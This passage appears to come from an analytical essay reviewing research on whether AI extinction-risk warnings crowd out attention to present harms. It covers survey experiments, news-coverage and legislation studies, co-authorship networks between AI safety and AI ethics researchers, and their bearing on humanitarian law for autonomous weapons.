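These results are evidence against displacement in individual minds, but they do not show whether it happens in budgets or agendas. Participants could rate every danger a ten, while a committee has limited time to divide among subjects. Suppose a committee divides ten hours in proportion to its members' concern, which is 8 for present harm and 5 for extinction. Present harm gets about 6.2 hours. If warnings then raise concern about extinction to 8, each subject gets five hours, so present harm loses more than an hour even though members are as concerned about it as before.

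The people who divide money and time are also a small group of officials, donors and editors, who hear warnings over years rather than once in an online survey. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes concluded cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Study 3 was partly a replication, but the same team ran it. The closest comparison from other researchers is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If this is right, campaigners worried about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harm, as FLI did in its 2026 advertisements. They have less reason to talk about humanitarian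 law, since the successful messages were not about war.

### Shares of the news and of the law

If extinction had crowded other dangers out of the news, it should take up much of the coverage. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. They used the language model GPT-4o to find and classify the harms each article reported, and identified 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm.

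Of these articles, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 per cent covered legal risks and risks to rights. Only 7.24 per cent, or about 1,180 articles, covered existential risks. This share was highest in Europe and the Middle East and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8 per cent).

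The figure of 7.24 per cent understates coverage of the catastrophic risk camp's concerns, because Allaham and colleagues counted help with building chemical or biological weapons under "content safety". In a test of the classification on 1,060 harms, GPT-4o put 14.6 per cent in a plainly wrong category. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls.

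The choice of categories matters even more. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers sorted news from six countries into different categories. One of these, "AI safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0 per cent of American articles that reported harms. It covers both systems that might destroy humanity and chatbots that work badly. Within this category, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning ones about weak guardrails. A reader could therefore cite the 20 per cent to make extinction look prominent, or the 7 per cent to make it look marginal.

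Neither scheme has a main category for military AI, so these studies can't show whether coverage of extinction displaced coverage of civilian deaths. Extinction's small share of coverage doesn't rule this out either, because a few hundred articles could still have replaced others. A better test would be whether weekly coverage of bias or drones fell after an event such as the extinction statement.

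Legislation could be tested in a similar way. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on an MIT project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents on how thoroughly each covers 24 kinds of risk. The scores run from 1 to 3, and good coverage requires specific references and several sentences of description. A researcher could use the scores to check whether coverage of discrimination fell after 2023 as coverage of loss of control rose. But the archive behind the scores usually leaves out general laws not written for AI, such as humanitarian law.

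So far, we can say only that lawmakers have addressed concerns from both camps. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) compares rules in the EU, the United States and China and lists seven kinds of risk that all three cover, including unsafe autonomous operation as well as discrimination and privacy violations.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately researchers in the two fields work. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that used at least one of 114 phrases typical of safety research or 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classified these by the phrases they contained: 2,874 as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics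 and 609 as mixed.

They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper in the collection. Homophily is the share of these links that join two people from the same group. Suppose there are twelve links among four safety researchers and four ethics researchers. Five are between safety researchers, five are between ethics researchers, and two are between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Homophily is ten out of twelve, or 83 per cent. If all eight had written with one another, 12 of the 28 links would be within a group, and homophily would be 43 per cent.

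Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. The figures for the separate fields are lower because a partnership between the fields counts once in the overall figure but appears in both fields' figures. In the earlier example, safety researchers have seven partnerships, of which five, or 71 per cent, are with each other and two are with ethics researchers. The ethics researchers also have five of their seven partnerships with each other, and the same two partnerships between the fields count in their figure too.

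To test whether chance could explain the result, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors many times. The shuffled networks were almost never as separated as the real one.

The 83.1 per cent figure does not show how many people work on both. Roytburg and Miller found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used phrases from both lists. The three published percentages fit together exactly if every author in the calculation belongs to one field or the other, in which case the mixed authors must have been left out or assigned to a side.

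Some other results are also weaker than they look. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on very few people. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors who would connect almost any two groups.

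The study also counted the pairs of authors linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. Such chains linked 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field, below the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. But they linked only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so part of the distance between the fields may reflect how loosely ethics researchers are connected to each other.

Co-authorship also misses much of what researchers learn from each other. An ethics researcher may read and cite safety papers for years without writing one. Roytburg and Miller did not count citations, journals or preprints. Even if the two groups were completely separate, they could be working independently without either crowding out the other.

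### Confrontation, coexistence and bridging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked what AI ethics and AI safety researchers do with each other's ideas. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, half from each field. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they extended an existing collection with work from 35 research laboratories and individual researchers.

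A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measured how directly the paper dealt with the other field's positions, and integration measured how far it combined the two fields' concerns. A paper's scores determined which of four modes it fell into.

| Mode | What researchers do | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | High | Low | 32 |
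| Disengagement | Leave the other field's concerns alone | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledge the other field but pursue a separate agenda | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Set out disagreements and work on shared problems | High | High | 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers with available full texts. The scores cannot show whether a researcher refused to engage, although the name suggests a refusal and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it that way. An engineer writing about image recognition in fog may have no reason to mention ethics, but the paper would still count as disengaged.

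Open hostility was rare. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, but the rates were only 1.48 and 0.34 per cent. Safety papers were more likely to combine the two fields' concerns. For papers in the three rarer modes, the researchers also recorded stances on particular risks and remedies. About 17 of the 1,254 stances rejected a risk or remedy outright, while 71 per cent endorsed one. The quarrel of 2023 was therefore not typical of researchers' papers.

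The scoring involved judgement, and when the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate. They then revised some of their scores after reading the model's explanations, which raised the agreement to substantial but made it a less independent check.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working on "bridging problems" that both fields already face, but do not ask the fields to merge or share a philosophy. One such problem is establishing what a test of an AI system proves, since researchers in both fields complain that popular tests do not measure what they are supposed to. Another is finding out when safeguards conflict. For example, methods that stop a model from producing toxic language can make it biased against marginalised groups.

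They also suggest joint work on independent oversight, races between developers, how openly developers should release models, and groups of AI systems that are safe separately but dangerous together. Only six papers in the three rarer modes dealt with that last problem.

Whether such work would settle anything depends on why people disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about whether AI companions are good for people. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, but the result suggests that evidence could change some minds about extinction.

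Experts' opinions also divide less neatly than the names of the camps imply. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted. Of these, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

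### From AI ethics to humanitarian law

Hoes and Gilardi's finding probably carries over best to humanitarian law. If five headlines about extinction do not make people worry less about bias or lost jobs, there is no obvious reason they would make people worry less about civilians killed by drones. But extinction and drone killings are more closely related subjects, since both involve machines that kill, so the effect could be larger in either direction. A researcher could test this by adding questions about autonomous weapons and then asking participants to divide a fixed sum between the two causes, a choice the study's rating scales did not require.

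The figure of 83.1 per cent doesn't apply to humanitarian law and catastrophic risk. Lawyers who write about proportionality rarely publish at computing conferences, so a network built from those conferences would miss most of them. Roytburg and Miller also sorted papers using phrases that divide the debate on weapons, with "meaningful human control" and "human dignity" under ethics, and "loss of control", "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race" under safety. Two papers about the same drone could fall into opposite fields because one discussed dignity and the other an arms race. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 guidelines, avoids this division by giving autonomous weapons as an example of a concern that is both short-term and long-term.

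The four modes can describe any two groups, but nobody has counted how often each occurs between the humanitarian and catastrophic risk camps. The ICRC and FLI coexisted when they cosponsored the New York forum in September 2026. They backed the same demand and did not have to resolve their differences over missile defences. The human rights groups that wrote to the court in the Anthropic case came closer to bridging when they used a study of simulated nuclear war to argue for protecting civilians.

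Some of the bridging problems apply to weapons almost unchanged. Lawyers who review a drone need to know whether a successful test predicts how it will behave in battle, just as developers need to know whether a test of a frontier model predicts how it will behave in use. Two armies may each test their drones thoroughly and still not know how the drones will react to each other, which is the problem that only six papers addressed.

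Koçak and colleagues' result applies only partly here. Evidence that drones misidentify fewer people than soldiers do might satisfy a lawyer worried about telling civilians from combatants, but not one whose objection to machines that kill is about values.
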